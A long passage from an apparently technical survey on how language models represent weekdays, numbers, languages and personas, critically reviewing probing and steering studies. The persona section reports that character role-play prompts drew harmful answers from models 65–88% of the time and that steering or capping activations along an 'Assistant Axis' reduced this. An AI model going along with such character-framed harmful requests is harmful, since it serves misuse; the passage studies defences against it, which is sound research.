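Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 prompts about weekdays and 144 about months:

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a circle alone is no evidence of an ability to calculate with it.

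For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation at the day's token to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) on a circle, where k is the day's number. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

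At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using the plane fitted at that layer put the new answer's score 2.58 above the old one's on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. The plane found through the autoencoder gave a smaller difference of 2.01 at layer 8 but worked better at other layers. At layer 6, it gave 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

Editing the circle also worked better than replacing all five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the circle edit erased any other trace of the original day, while the five-component edit left the rest of the activation unchanged. The experiments are good evidence that the circle carries the identity of the day, but they don't show that the model computes the answer by rotating around it.

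Llama 3.1 8B represents the months as a circle but apparently doesn't use that circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers "What is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8, then converting 14 to February. The circle of months is present at the word "August". At the final token, where the calculation takes place, information about the answer appears at layer 18, but a circle of answers appears reliably only at layers 22 to 25.

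The researchers copied the model's intermediate result between two kinds of prompt. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the months question into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Even when the model got a months question wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October, the copied result was the correct sum in 63% of cases.

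The model represents the sum itself on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 14 and 24 share a point on it. Just 28 neurons at layer 18 perform much of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, and switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. The model therefore calculates with circles of numbers, even when the task involves months or weekdays. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

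### Is anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle of seven days could represent the time of the week continuously. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards Monday and "very late" shifted it towards Wednesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that control phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far. Clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The model did represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

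They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation as far as halfway toward the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steps of the same size along a direction outside the circle, which separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps on the circle either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Thursday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the circle's centre to one of the days, and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. If the model averaged the two days' activations, weighted by probability, as in the belief simplices of the small trained networks, the points should fill the straight line between the two days. But these sentences describe a schedule that includes both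 days, which isn't quite the same as being uncertain which day it is.

In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven separate clusters. Context had mostly shifted all seven days together, so a plot without this correction could make the separate clusters look continuous.

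Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect much later in the network. The effect changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. In Llama, the late layer was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as it was at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* had reported smooth changes along a curve through the seven means, but Gupta and colleagues point out that those edits were made near the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the changes.

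The weekday looks like an ordinary categorical variable with seven states, and the circle describes how similar those states are. This fits the word-statistics account, which assigns positions to the seven words but not to the points between them. Colours and dates vary continuously, so they could behave differently.

### Scales with two ends

Many ordered variables aren't cyclic. Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999 lie along an open, winding curve in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99).

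They suggest that a network might bend such a scale so that later layers can compute more from it with linear readouts. If three values lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, no single threshold can isolate the middle one. Adding the square as a second coordinate gives (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a threshold of 0.5 on that coordinate isolates the middle value. On the curve (z, z²), the linear readout 2cz − z² is highest at z = c, so every value can have its own detector.

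*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* measured how many principal components are needed to capture 90% of the variation among the class means, in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. The researchers then replaced an activation's part along the top three components with that of a token with a different value, and measured how much a linear probe's accuracy fell. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

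| Variable | Values | Components needed (all three models) | Probe accuracy before | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 11 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Column in a table | 9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Indentation of code | 6 | 2–3 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Row in a table | 15 | 1–4 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Replacing three random directions lowered accuracy by less than 0.01 in each case. The size of a number, in powers of ten, needed four or five components and showed no clear order, although a linear probe could partly recover it.

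The small number of components is informative for table columns, whose nine means could have spanned eight dimensions, but less so for brackets. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean for depth 0 stands apart while those for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, so the single component may mostly distinguish tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them. The bracket probe was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53 to 57% on new tokens. The replacement experiment tests only what a probe can decode, so it remains unknown whether the models use these directions when they generate text.

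### Curved beliefs about numbers

A model can also be uncertain about a value on a scale. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution, so the researchers could compare its activations with a known mean and spread.

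As the mean went from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth, strongly curved path. A multinomial probe still identified which of nine means a list had, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs such as 350 and 400, but did worse on pairs further along the path. The direction for "higher" therefore changes along the scale, and a single difference-of-means vector can't represent it everywhere.

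The curvature also affected steering. Steering halfway along the straight line from the activations for 300 to those for 700 made the model predict numbers centred near 500 but far too spread out. Following the curved path moved the centre while keeping the spread much closer to 100. When the list switched from 300 to 700, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

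Mixing two predictions does not automatically produce the extra spread on the straight path. At the output layer, the midpoint between two context vectors gives the geometric mean of their probabilities. If both predictions are exact bell curves with the same spread, the result is another bell curve with that spread, centred halfway between them. The widening must come from something else, perhaps the normalisation before the output layer or inaccurate probabilities far from the centre. Sarfati and colleagues used only numerical lists, so their result is weak evidence for proposals that other variables, such as a model's persona, form a curved space.

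### What flat methods lose

The weekday circle is nonlinear only in that it is curved, and a linear probe can still read the day from it. A multinomial probe can use the weights (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) for day k. For each day, the score is then 1 for the correct class, 0.62 for the two neighbouring classes, and −0.22 or −0.90 for the other four. The correct class always scores highest, even without constant terms, and a threshold of 0.8 makes each score a perfect one-versus-rest probe.

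The probe's accuracy doesn't measure the order of the days. Mistaking Tuesday for Monday lowers it as much as mistaking Friday for Monday, and it would be just as high if the days were shuffled around the circle. The order is still present in the probe's weights, and comparing the weight vectors can reveal it. Sarfati and colleagues found that these vectors were similar for neighbouring means and less similar for means further apart.

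The path between two values is harder to recover. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday in the circle's plane, Tuesday and Wednesday tie for the highest score at 0.20, while Monday and Thursday each score 0.05. In a regular simplex, Monday and Thursday would tie for the highest score instead. The same is true in the seven-day example with halving similarities if all six dimensions are kept and each day's score is its dot product with the midpoint. Monday and Thursday then score 0.17, and Tuesday and Wednesday score −0.02.

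A two-dimensional plot can't show which days a straight-line edit to the activation will pass through. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation within the circle's plane, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle, but they had set all the other dimensions to their average. Adding the full difference between the mean activations for Monday and Thursday also changes those other dimensions, and could take the model directly from one day to the other.

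## Which language: evidence from multilingual models

Language is the easiest categorical variable to study in a large model because translating a text changes its language and leaves its content nearly the same. Software can also reliably identify the language of most texts, so researchers can use it to label an experiment's inputs and outputs.

### Extracting a language vector

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, used sentences translated into many languages. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all sentences in one language, then subtracted the mean over all languages to get that language's vector. If an activation is the sum of a content part and a language part, the subtraction removes the content part, which is the same in every language's average because the sentences are the same.

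The vectors for K languages are class means with the overall mean subtracted, so they always span at most K − 1 dimensions. Finding them in a subspace of that size is therefore no evidence about the model. The vectors also cannot distinguish a simplex from a set of orthogonal directions, because the subtraction removes the shared component.

### Reading the language at each layer

In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes to identify which of five languages a sentence was in from the activation at its last token, at every layer of six models. Accuracy was about 20% before the first layer, no better than guessing, but each model's average was between 93% and 99.8% after it. The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the last token, which is often a punctuation mark, so accuracy probably jumps because attention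 brings in information from earlier words.

In five of the models, nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, they did 4.5 points better, with the largest gap for Chinese (80.1% against 71.6%). Linear probes can still read language easily, though not quite as well as Kim and Lee's text suggests. The text gives the linear probes' average as 99.8%, but the model averages in the paper's table range from 85.5% to 96.2%.

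Kim and Lee also assigned every token in the vocabulary to the language whose probe direction was most similar to the token's unembedding vector. Of the tokens assigned to Chinese, 16.4% were actually Chinese in models trained on a lot of Chinese text, compared with 3.9% in models trained mainly on English. They conclude that the training data shape the geometry, but they don't compare these figures with the share of Chinese tokens in each vocabulary, the figure expected from a random direction. For Spanish, French and German, the corresponding figure was at most 2%, partly because Kim and Lee identified tokens in those languages by their accented letters.

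*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of steering in 32 languages, reports that the language vectors in Llama 3.1 8B become less similar with depth and are most distinct in layers 22 to 32. This is compatible with Kim and Lee's result, since a probe can separate two classes many layers before their means are far apart.

### Twenty-eight contrasts among eight languages

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied Park and colleagues' methods to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They studied the output layers of Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they collected pairs of translated words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary and averaged the differences between their unembedding vectors. They measured angles with the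 causal inner product, which whitens the unembedding vectors.

Each word pair was left out in turn and projected onto the direction estimated from the others, to test whether the contrast was stable. Most of the left-out pairs had positive projections, while random word pairs scattered around zero. The separation was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. In running text, French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia also separated along contrasts involving either language, and to some extent along Italian to Portuguese, but hardly at all along male to female.

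Most contrasts without a language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this result by itself, so they rely on the exceptions, which they find follow linguistic kinship. This is a sensible response to the objection from random categories, because whitening alone should not produce larger overlaps between related languages. But they judge the pattern from a heat map, and they note that poorly represented languages also have larger overlaps. Contrasts with German overlap with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises its nouns. Spelling may also explain some of the kinship pattern.

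Near-orthogonality between such contrasts is also what a simplex predicts. In a regular simplex, the edges from English to French and from German to Spanish have no corner in common and are exactly perpendicular. Suppose instead that the language vectors have length one, with a dot product of 0.3 within a family and 0.1 between families. Then

(French − English)·(Spanish − German) = 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

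Each contrast has a squared length of 1.8, so the cosine is 0.22. The English-to-German and French-to-Spanish contrasts each stay within one family and remain perpendicular to each other. Kinship should therefore cause overlap mainly between contrasts that cross the same family boundary. Looking for this pattern would be a more precise test than looking for a general resemblance to the family tree.

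In all three models, the four languages of each family formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family. As with the animal categories, this is weak evidence by itself. The irregularities are more informative, since languages with similar words or spelling were closer together within each tetrahedron.

Marinov and colleagues also tried steering by adding a language direction to the context vector, with a strength between 0 and 1. The log-odds of the target language's words rose fairly steadily, but the effect on generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the words were split into tokens.

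### One component for two languages

In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) applied principal component analysis to parallel sentences, without using the language labels, to look for the line through two languages' class means. If the two means are a distance d apart and the languages are equally common, this separation adds d²/4 to the variance along that line. The first principal component should therefore follow language if d²/4 is large compared with the variation in content.

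This usually worked in the two small models Goncharov and colleagues studied. A classifier that used only the first component of the final layer was 96 to 100% accurate for every language pair, and did worst on English and Spanish. For English and Hindi in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best steering coefficient had the opposite sign from all the others, which they take as evidence that the first component there mostly captured something other than language.

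With more languages, a single component misses most of the differences between them. If five languages were equally far apart, forming a regular simplex, each of the four dimensions would hold a quarter of the variation. Real languages are unevenly spaced, so the first component captures the broadest division. Goncharov and colleagues plot English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Hindi together and suggest that the first component captures a coarse division and the second captures finer properties.

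### What "few dimensions" means

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) uses "dimensions" to mean individual entries in the activation vector. Its method selects 400 of them per language, about 8 to 10% of the total, using only 50 sentences. A single direction can have 400 large entries, so this finding doesn't conflict with the one-component result.

The selected entries overlap more for related languages. In Llama 2 7B, French and Spanish share 152 of their 400 entries, French and Japanese share 88, and two random sets would share about 39. Chinese and Japanese share the most (193) although they belong to different families, which suggests that shared characters and vocabulary matter too. However, the method picked the entries that changed most between a middle layer and the last one, so some of the overlap may come from entries that grow with depth in any language.

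In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the class means hold all the information about language. Using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they averaged the activations by language for thousands of competition mathematics problems in 11 languages. They then took the activations for a second set of easier problems, removed the ten dimensions along which the 11 means differ, and trained a new probe on what was left. The probe still identified the language with at least 99.7% accuracy.

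The probe's success is consistent with the theorem in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess once all class means are equal. Removing the ten dimensions equalises the means only on the problems used to find them, so the means must still have differed on the second set. The vector from English to French must therefore depend somewhat on the kind of text, and an activation is only approximately the sum of a content part and a fixed language part.

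Punglia and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between a problem and its translation lies within the ten dimensions. On the second set, the share was only 24 to 45% at the middle layers where the fit was worst. Translation changes the wording and the number of tokens as well as the language, so some of the remaining difference may have little to do with language itself. For the competition problems in one model, the best ten dimensions captured 48% of the difference and the best hundred 74%.

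A model could in principle encode language in far fewer dimensions. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that the number of extra dimensions needed for L languages grows only with the logarithm of L. Their construction attaches a fixed offset for each language to the content vector, and 7,000 offsets fit into 30 dimensions. That many points can't form a simplex in 30 dimensions, but the offsets all have the same length, so each is a corner of their convex hull and a single threshold can isolate it. Such a model couldn't represent every mixture of languages unambiguously. The small models that Bafna and colleagues trained were much less efficient, with differences between translations taking up as much as half of the available dimensions.

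### Steering with a difference of means

*CLaS-Bench* asks a model 70 questions in each of 32 languages and steers the answers towards each of the 32 in turn. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the answer is in the target language, and how relevant another model judges it to be. The averages for two models were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
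| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Difference of means in a sparse autoencoder | 42.3 | not tested |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 15.1 | 7.1 |

The benchmark's developers suggest that the probe and discriminant analysis overfit their training data. Another possible explanation is geometric. Both methods seek a direction that separates languages reliably, so they avoid directions in which other variables cause a lot of variation. In the earlier example with language and topic, the resulting vector had a cosine of only 0.1 with the difference between the class means. An edit of length 5 along that vector would move the activation only 0.5 along the difference. When Aya was edited with the probe's vector, its answers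 were almost always relevant (93.8%) but rarely in the target language (8.6%), as one would expect if the edit barely moved the activation towards the target.

The probe and discriminant analysis also compare the target with a pool of other languages, while the difference of means compares it with the source language alone. This difference probably matters less. If the 32 means formed a regular simplex, the two directions would have a cosine of √(32/62), or about 0.72.

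The principal-component method fails for another reason. It projects the current activation onto the 20 directions in which the target language's activations vary most, then adds the result to the activation. Those directions capture how texts in that language differ from each other, so they don't necessarily point towards the language itself. In Llama, this edit reduced relevance to 8.9%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the difference of means used 10 million tokens per language and discriminant analysis only 100,000. The advantage over instructions also depends on the model. Llama often answered in the language of the question instead of the requested one, which Aya rarely did.

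Difference-of-means steering worked badly in Llama for several languages with little training data, including Tibetan (8.5), Maltese (15.6) and Georgian (32.9). An instruction in English scored 68.7 for Maltese and 80.3 for Georgian, so the model can write in both languages and the problem is the steering. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), which covers nine models and 30 languages, may help explain this. In many layers, activations are more similar to one another in languages with less data, and they tend to vary more unevenly across directions. A fixed steering step might therefore miss the target language more easily, but neither study tests this.

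### Steering every layer

Sterz and colleagues steer at every layer, adding the target language's vector and subtracting the source language's. They used this to correct a common fault, in which a model is asked to reply in a different language from the question's but answers in the wrong language. When the questions were in several languages, Llama 3.1 8B answered in the requested language 33.1% of the time without steering and 93.7% with it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language rose from 16.6% to 25.4%.

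Steering did little damage to the model's knowledge. When Sterz and colleagues steered Llama towards the language it was already using, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test changed by at most 0.4 points in any of five languages. They also trained a more flexible edit on 4,400 examples. In Llama, this edit was slightly worse than the simple difference at producing the right language (91.4%) but gave more correct answers (40.6%). The simple difference therefore contains most of what is needed to change the language, though it is not the best edit for preserving the content.

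They then removed steering from one layer of Qwen2.5 at a time. Performance fell most when they left out the first layers or layers 22 to 27, so the middle layers seem to matter least.

### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of layer

The weak result for sparse autoencoders in *CLaS-Bench* may partly reflect their training data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text in 21 languages with otherwise identical ones trained only on English. The multilingual version steered Gemma 2 9B better on every measure of language and quality in translation and summarisation, with smaller gains in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments don't include a difference of means applied directly to the activations, so they don't show that an autoencoder improves on this simpler method.

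The study also proposes a rule for choosing which layer to steer before doing any steering. The rule computes the correlations between the language vectors at each layer, finds the share f of their variation along the strongest axis, and selects layers where f is close to 0.5. If all the language vectors lay on one line, f would be 1, and for a regular simplex of 21 languages it would be 1/20. The rule picked layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama, the same layers where steering towards a new language best balanced control and quality.

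The rule made useful predictions in two models, but the developers' explanation of why it works is doubtful. They interpret f as structure that the languages share. But each vector measures one language against the others, so the vectors can't all point the same way. A strong axis must have languages at both ends, perhaps English at one and most of the rest at the other.

### Why one study found so little control

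Marinov and colleagues had only weak control over the output language, which seems surprising given these results, but their edit differed in at least three ways. They changed the context vector just before the output, so no later layer could adapt to the change. They derived their directions from pairs of single words, so they may have missed grammar and word order. Their edits were also small. If a model prefers an English word to its French translation by 10,000 to 1, the log-odds must change by more than 9.2 before French becomes more likely, so a steady rise of 2 or 3 would leave the output in English.

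The size of the edit seems to matter a great deal. In *CLaS-Bench*, a strength of 1 was enough at early layers of Llama, but the best results around layer 20 needed a strength of 5. Strong edits at early layers made the text incoherent. Goncharov and colleagues steered only the last two layers and still had a large effect. Their edit multiplies an activation's language component by 1 + s. Their best values of s were often near −5, so the component often ended up on the opposite side of the mean, about four times as far away. The outputs sometimes became repetitive, and small changes in s could ruin them. One possible reason is that the same edit pushes an activation already on the English side towards the other language.

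The prompt also affects the results. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, overwriting the 400 entries at one layer produced the intended language 91% of the time in Llama 2 7B and 97% in the 13B model. But the prompt already specified a translation into an unnamed "target language", so the edit only had to determine which language. Sterz and colleagues named the language in the prompt in their main tests. When they left the name out, steering alone still worked better than an instruction alone in Llama and Gemma, though Gemma needed a stronger edit. No study has varied the layer, the direction and the strength in Marinov and colleagues' set-up, so it remains unclear which of them limited the control.

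A change of language can also be mistaken for some other improvement. Punglia and colleagues tested a method that weakens the language component in a model's middle layers to help it reason. The best version raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

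### An irregular simplex

The evidence fits an irregular simplex best. Each language has its own mean, related languages have means that are closer together, and adding the vector from one mean to another usually changes the output language. Separate studies found that languages group by family in the output layer, in the activations and in sparse autoencoders, so the grouping is unlikely to be a side effect of whitening. Nothing suggests that the languages are arranged in an order or a circle. However, these studies mostly compare means and don't show whether the space between them is flat.

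Code-switched text, which mixes two languages, could test both flatness and exclusivity. Suppose four languages have orthogonal directions of length one. If the model treats a text as half English and half French, the activation should lie midway between the two means, with barycentric coordinates (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). If it represents both languages at full strength, the activation is the sum of the two directions. Projected onto the flat space containing the simplex, that sum has coordinates (0.75, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25). The negative coordinates place it outside the simplex, so researchers could distinguish the two cases without knowing where the origin is.

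Goncharov and colleagues used code-switched prompts but didn't make this measurement. They took the first 20 words of English talks and translated the second half into another language. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B continued with mixed text, scoring 0.59 to 0.81 on an index of code-switching, compared with 0.02 for purely English prompts. The best edits reduced this to between 0.01 and 0.11. The results show that the output can mix languages and that one direction affects the mixture. They provide little evidence about exclusivity, because the model could still represent each next word as being in exactly one language, with uncertainty about which one. The prompts also ended with about ten words in a single language. Natural code-switching, where speakers change language at many points and often change back, would give more activations for which the next language is uncertain.

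## Which persona: axis, categories or curved space

A model can play a teacher who talks like a pirate, whereas a text in French is not also in German. Persona may therefore be a mixture of several characters or a position in a continuous space, rather than a categorical variable. In that case, it would have no list of K values to find.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a persona. Some mean a character with a job and a history, and others mean a trait such as flattery. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) includes using emoji and answering in Chinese among its six personas, although a model can do both at once.

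### Do personas exclude each other?

A chat model's default persona is the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train it to play. If personas were mutually exclusive, a model would stop being the Assistant when it took on another role. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 3 4B by using sparse autoencoders to compare the Assistant with four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote.

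The roles kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role. Of the features the researchers selected, the Assistant and all four roles shared 24 at layer 9 but only 9 at layer 22, where features specific to each role were more common. Story characters mostly lacked the Assistant's features. This model seems to represent a role as the Assistant with something added.

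Whether the model is playing a character at all looks more like a category. Another feature was active in 7.7% of Assistant samples but in 91 to 100% of samples for each role, with similar strength whenever it was active. But the autoencoder sets weak activations to zero, which can make a gradual variable look as if it were either on or off. A related feature was active in 45% of the teacher's samples, compared with at least 97.5% for the other roles.

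Styles of reasoning overlap too. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for eight "reasoning personas", such as planner, explorer and verifier. By the paper's measure, these vectors spanned only 1.9 to 3.7 dimensions, whereas eight corners of a regular simplex would span seven equally important ones. The paper points out that one paragraph can combine exploring, solving and verifying. But the vectors predicted whether answers were correct no better than random directions did, so they may not represent the styles well.

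Results for personality traits conflict. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one group that combined traits by adding nearly perpendicular vectors, and another that found that the vectors for the five standard personality traits depend on one another.

### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main differences among 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they used five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and asked 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, somewhat or not at all.

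The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so one role could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". After they dropped groups with fewer than ten responses, each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

These vectors are class means. Explaining 70% of their variance took 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If Gemma's 448 vectors formed a regular simplex, explaining the same share would take 313. So the roles are far from equally different from one another. But a few tight clusters of similar roles would also need only a few components, so the result doesn't show that persona space is continuous.

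The first component ran from roles such as "bard" and "trickster" to roles such as "evaluator" and "consultant", and the roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). Lu and colleagues then projected the default Assistant's mean activation onto the components, using a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. The Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first component but at least 0.27 from either end of the other nine they checked, so the first component roughly measures distance from the Assistant.

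Any corner of a simplex lies at one end of the contrast between itself and the average of the other corners, so an "English axis" computed that way would exist even if English had no special status. The Assistant's position on the component is more informative because the component was computed from the other roles. But separating "fully" from "somewhat" role-played responses builds a related difference into the data, since the model still calls itself an AI in the "somewhat" responses.

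Repeating the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, scored from 0 to 100, avoids that split. This also produced a low-dimensional space, with traits such as "calm" and "methodical" at one end of the first component and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

### Steering and capping along the axis

For their interventions, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's mean activation minus the average of all fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

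Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When Qwen was asked to be an economist, its unsteered reply still named Alibaba as its developer, but its steered reply gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Qwen tended to produce invented human lives and Gemma nonhuman identities, while Llama produced both about equally. Stronger steering often led to mystical, poetic language. Steering away from the Assistant therefore does not select a particular persona, which is the expected result if the axis contrasts the Assistant with the average of all other personas.

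Steering in the other direction, towards the Assistant, significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Before steering, these prompts led to harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same requests without a character.

Constant steering also changes responses that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping:

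h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a minimum. If τ is 2 and an activation's component along the axis is −1, the edit adds 3v. If the component is already above 2, nothing changes. Applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

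The axis still misses much of what distinguishes one persona from another. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Across roles, position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52. Lu and colleagues think it is probably wrong to assume that the Assistant corresponds to a linear direction.

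### More than one direction

Malik and ElSherief represent each persona by a subspace with several dimensions. They find its directions by repeatedly training a probe and deleting the probe's direction, which is the older erasure method that Belrose and colleagues compared with LEACE. To strengthen or weaken the persona, they multiply the part of the activation inside the subspace by a constant.

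In Llama 3 8B, this lowered a score for emoji use by 54.0% in one direction and raised it by 71.4% in the other. Adding or subtracting a difference of means changed the score less, by 16.7% and 30%. However, the difference of means suppressed refusals more (21.6% against 4.3%).

This method removes more directions than it needs to, so the number it finds doesn't measure how many dimensions a persona has. For two classes, such as prompts with and without a persona, LEACE removes only one direction. The comparison also switches from adding a fixed vector to multiplying the existing activations. Malik and ElSherief credit this switch for the stronger effects, so it is unclear how much the extra dimensions contribute.

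### A curved space of 2,000 personas

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue in *PersonaManifold* that personas lie on a curved surface. They gave about 2,000 persona descriptions, including 500 of literary characters, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered 40 questions about everyday situations as each persona. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona, and averaged the differences.

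Two methods estimate that this set of points has between 15 and 23 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands available. A flat 20-dimensional surface would give the same estimate, so the evidence for curvature comes from distances instead.

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays on a surface. Xu and colleagues approximated geodesics by linking each persona to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. They also rescaled directions, so that a step counts as longer if nearby personas rarely differ in that direction.

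They then tested whether distances between activations predict similarity in behaviour, using the personas' answers to 150 other questions. Each test item has an anchor persona, one that behaves similarly and one that behaves at least three times as differently. A distance succeeds if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor. Guessing would succeed half the time, and human judges agreed with the labels in 86.1% of the cases they checked. The success rates were:

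| Distance | Route | Scaling of directions | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | straight line | equal | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | straight line | unequal | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Isomap | neighbour graph | equal | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Geodesic | neighbour graph | unequal | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

On Llama, unequal scaling alone adds 2.2 points, the graph alone adds 3.7, and the two together add 6.1. So over a third of the gain requires neither the graph nor curvature. The graph's share is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 63.8% for what appears to be the same graph with equal scaling. If it is the same, the graph alone would add only 1.7 points. Even the best distance measure fails on almost a third of the items.

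### Would flat clusters look the same?

*Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) proves that a neighbour graph can recover distances along a surface if every point on the surface has a sample close by. Xu and colleagues checked their method on a rolled-up sheet and a sphere, both two-dimensional, with 5,000 points each, or about 71 points per dimension (√5000). Two thousand personas in 22 dimensions amount to about 1.4 per dimension (the 22nd root of 2,000).

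With so few points, even neighbours are not very close. The graph for Llama links each persona to about 110 others. In a flat, bell-shaped cloud of 2,000 points in 22 dimensions, a typical point's 110th-nearest neighbour is about four fifths as far away as an average point. Links that long can cut across any bend in the surface. Using fewer neighbours would not necessarily help. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) notes that too many neighbours bias the estimated geodesics, while too few make them noisy or break the graph apart.

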